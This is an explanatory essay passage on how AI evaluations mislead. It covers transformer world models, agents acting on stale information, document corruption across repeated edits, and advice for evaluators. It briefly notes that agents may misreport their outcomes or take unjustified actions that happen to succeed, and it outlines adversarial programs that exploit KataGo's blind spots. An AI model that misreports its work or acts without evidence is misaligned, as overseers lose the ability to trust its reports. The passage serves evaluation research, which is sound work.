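Accurate predictions can also give a misleading impression of what a model has learned. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer could make the same step from orbits to a general law. They trained a 109-million-parameter model on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

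They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. If the network had learned Newton's law, those examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they searched for the formula that best described the predicted forces. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

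where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples. One of them was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the format of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not calculate the force. In a simpler setting with one planet, the researchers gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and used linear probes to see what they had learned:

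| Positions the network received | Fit for the force (R²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer record predicted orbits more accurately, so learning ellipses was a good solution to its task. That solution becomes a weakness when someone uses the network for a task that depends on the force. The probes don't show that either network used this information, but the results suggest that the failure came partly from choices about the data and design, and not from a general limit of transformers.

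Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten true forces from each of five solar systems and had them fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so this is weak evidence about whether the models have learned Newton's law.

Their results for Othello bear more directly on illegal moves. After further training to write out the board, networks often got some squares wrong, but their boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. A network can therefore pass a test of legal moves with only part of the board right. The transformer had still learned something useful about the board from predicting Othello moves. When the researchers trained it to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network that started from random weights.

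### Superhuman skill with an exploitable gap

Go programs that play at a superhuman level can still have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to exploit one such system, KataGo, and they won more than 97% of their games against it. The attacking programs did not play Go well, but they led KataGo into serious blunders. The same attack also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn to use it without a computer's help. Training KataGo to defend against the attack did not remove the weakness.

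A check for illegal moves would not have prevented these losses, because a blunder is a legal move, and KataGo's results against ordinary opponents did not predict them. Its skill may still have been real, but the losses show that a high average score is weak evidence of safety when someone has a reason to look for weaknesses. An automated system that approves insurance claims, for example, will have to deal with people who want to deceive it.

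### Errors that no rule exposes

A referee program rejects an illegal move at once. Software catches some comparable errors, which *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) calls invalid actions, meaning actions whose preconditions are not met, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The agent (a model that acts through software) wastes a step but may at least get an error message. An agent that has lost track of its current folder might delete a different file with the same name, and the computer would report success.

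A summary of a medical record can contain the same kind of mistake without looking wrong. Suppose a patient's record lists a blood thinner in March, and a June entry notes that a doctor stopped it. A summary that still included the drug would look normal. Its information would be out of date, as the bishop's position on b5 was, but no rule forbids the sentence that mentions the drug.

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested how agents deal with outdated information in a simulated workplace. In one task, an agent used email, a calendar and a booking site to arrange a clinic appointment. After the site had displayed the location of a session, the researchers changed it without telling the agent. Claude Opus 5 got these results:

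| Extra information before confirming | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check the original page, with a link | 2 of 16 |
| The current location | 15 of 16 |

In a second task, the agent approved insurance claims, and the limit on payments changed after it had loaded the policy. The correct amount was

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

The policy limit had fallen from $800 to $500, so an agent using the old limit would approve $800 instead of $500 on a $1,000 claim with a $100 deductible. Opus 5 rechecked the policy without a reminder and was right in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in one of ten cases, and in nine of ten when the approval page showed the current policy.

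Nobody had told these agents about the change, so they had not forgotten anything. The tasks measured whether they checked again before acting, and a person who had looked up the location a few minutes earlier might also have booked the wrong one. Even so, Opus 5 was reliable in one office task and failed nearly every time in another, so success in one kind of work is a poor predictor of success in another.

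### Twenty edits to the same document

In longer jobs, a model often has to build on its own earlier work. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each edit came with a second instruction to undo it. For example, a model split a ledger into files by type of expense and then merged them back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original document, so the researchers could measure the damage by comparing the final document with the original.

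The table shows how closely the documents matched the originals for six of the models.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |

On average, the 19 models lost about half of the content. The scores weight parts of a document differently, so a score of 80.9% doesn't mean that 19.1% of the words were wrong. A single changed digit can matter a great deal, for example if a recipe lists 800 grams of butter instead of 200.

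Each edit was made in a new session where the model received the full documents, so a long conversation can't explain the damage. The errors were in the documents and carried over from one edit to the next, as a misplaced bishop does when a model copies a chess position.

Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20, so a short test could not have predicted which would do better. A short test would also have predicted the size of the loss poorly. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had lost the same proportion with every two edits as it did with the first two, it would have finished at 72%, nine points below its actual score.

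Errors can also make later errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before answering reduced it. Calculations that assume independent errors can therefore overestimate success on long tasks. Small gains in accuracy per step still make much longer tasks possible.

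### What outside checking can guarantee

Ordinary code can reject every illegal chess move, but it doesn't improve the legal ones. A player that picks legal moves at random never breaks a rule, and giving GPT-4.1 a list of legal moves made it worse at chess puzzles.

Checking works best in formal mathematics, where a program called a proof assistant verifies that every step follows from earlier ones. A model can make any number of failed attempts because the program accepts only valid proofs. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove.

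An outside checker can also track the state of an agent's task and block actions that break the rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested such a checker on tasks governed by an airline's policy. It raised the success rate of a model with 235 billion parameters from 39% to 54%, but made no difference to one with 35 billion parameters that rarely broke the policy. In another benchmark, agents had to recognise a cue to act, and an automatic judgement about the cue was sometimes wrong. Enforcing that judgement made the smaller model do worse than it did with only a record of the conversation.

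Programs that grade agents make mistakes too. Kadu and colleagues tested their own grading system on deliberately corrupted records. It accepted none of the 26 records in one set as clean, but in a second set, from outside the project, it caught only 25 of 39, while simple checks of the logs caught four.

An agent can also reach a correct result through an unjustified action, just as a player with the wrong board in mind can make a legal move. For example, it might refund the right customer without checking who made the complaint. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) therefore examines whether the evidence an agent gathered before acting supported its action, even when the outcome was correct.

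Many important decisions have no complete checker. Software can compare a prescription with the allergies in a patient's record, but it can't confirm that the record is up to date or that the treatment is the best one. When a decision passes the available checks, people might become less careful about what those checks don't cover.

### The case against generalising from chess

Chess is a marginal skill for a general-purpose model. Developers have little reason to train such a model to follow a game from a list of moves, because a short program can do that perfectly. In real work, an agent can usually reopen a file, query a database or run code instead of keeping track of the current state itself. Illegal moves might therefore reveal a weakness that hardly matters outside chess.

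The document-editing results partly support this view, because performance varied widely between fields. Of the 19 models, 17 edited Python code essentially without loss, while even Gemini 3.1 Pro met the researchers' standard of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. An illegal-move rate can't predict how often a model will damage a Python program.

But having a tool doesn't ensure that a model will use it well. In the clinic task, Opus 5 could have reopened the original page, but it usually failed even with a reminder and a link. Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and the models' final scores averaged about six points lower than without tools. The researchers used a basic setup and note that a better one might help.

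Chess evidence is most useful for showing how tests can mislead. A model can play well and still break the rules, fail with one prompt and succeed with another, or handle familiar positions much better than strange ones. Evaluators should check for each of these patterns in other fields, but they can't infer from chess how common the patterns will be.

### Advice for evaluators

Evaluators should report the error rate per step and the share of whole tasks that fail, and measure the failure share directly on tasks of realistic length. They should also state how many retries they allowed and how serious the errors were. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) separates what an agent did from what it reported, and checks whether the agent completed a change, made it twice or described the outcome truthfully, since final scores alone could hide these differences.

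Small samples are not enough where failures have serious consequences. Opus 5 succeeded in all ten of its attempts at insurance claims, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. An evaluator would need about 3,000 tasks without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the model fails fewer than one in 1,000.

The tests should include unfamiliar cases that follow the same rules. In a hospital, these might be patients with rare combinations of conditions or records that arrive in an unusual order. Evaluators can also present the same facts in two different orders and check that the answer stays the same, change a fact halfway through the task, or pay someone to search for failures. They should test basic skills directly, including those any human expert would have.

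Evaluators should test each task with several prompts, because the range of results shows how much performance depends on wording. Reporting only the best result would overstate how reliable the model is for ordinary users. If an organisation has already chosen a prompt, evaluators should report the results for that prompt separately.

Finally, evaluators should test the model with and without its tools. The results with tools show how the complete system performs, and the comparison shows how much it depends on the tools. If possible, they should also test the model with an accurate summary of the current state and, separately, with a program that blocks forbidden actions. A model that improves with the summary was probably working from an incomplete or outdated record. If it still makes mistakes, evaluators should examine its individual steps before deciding what went wrong.
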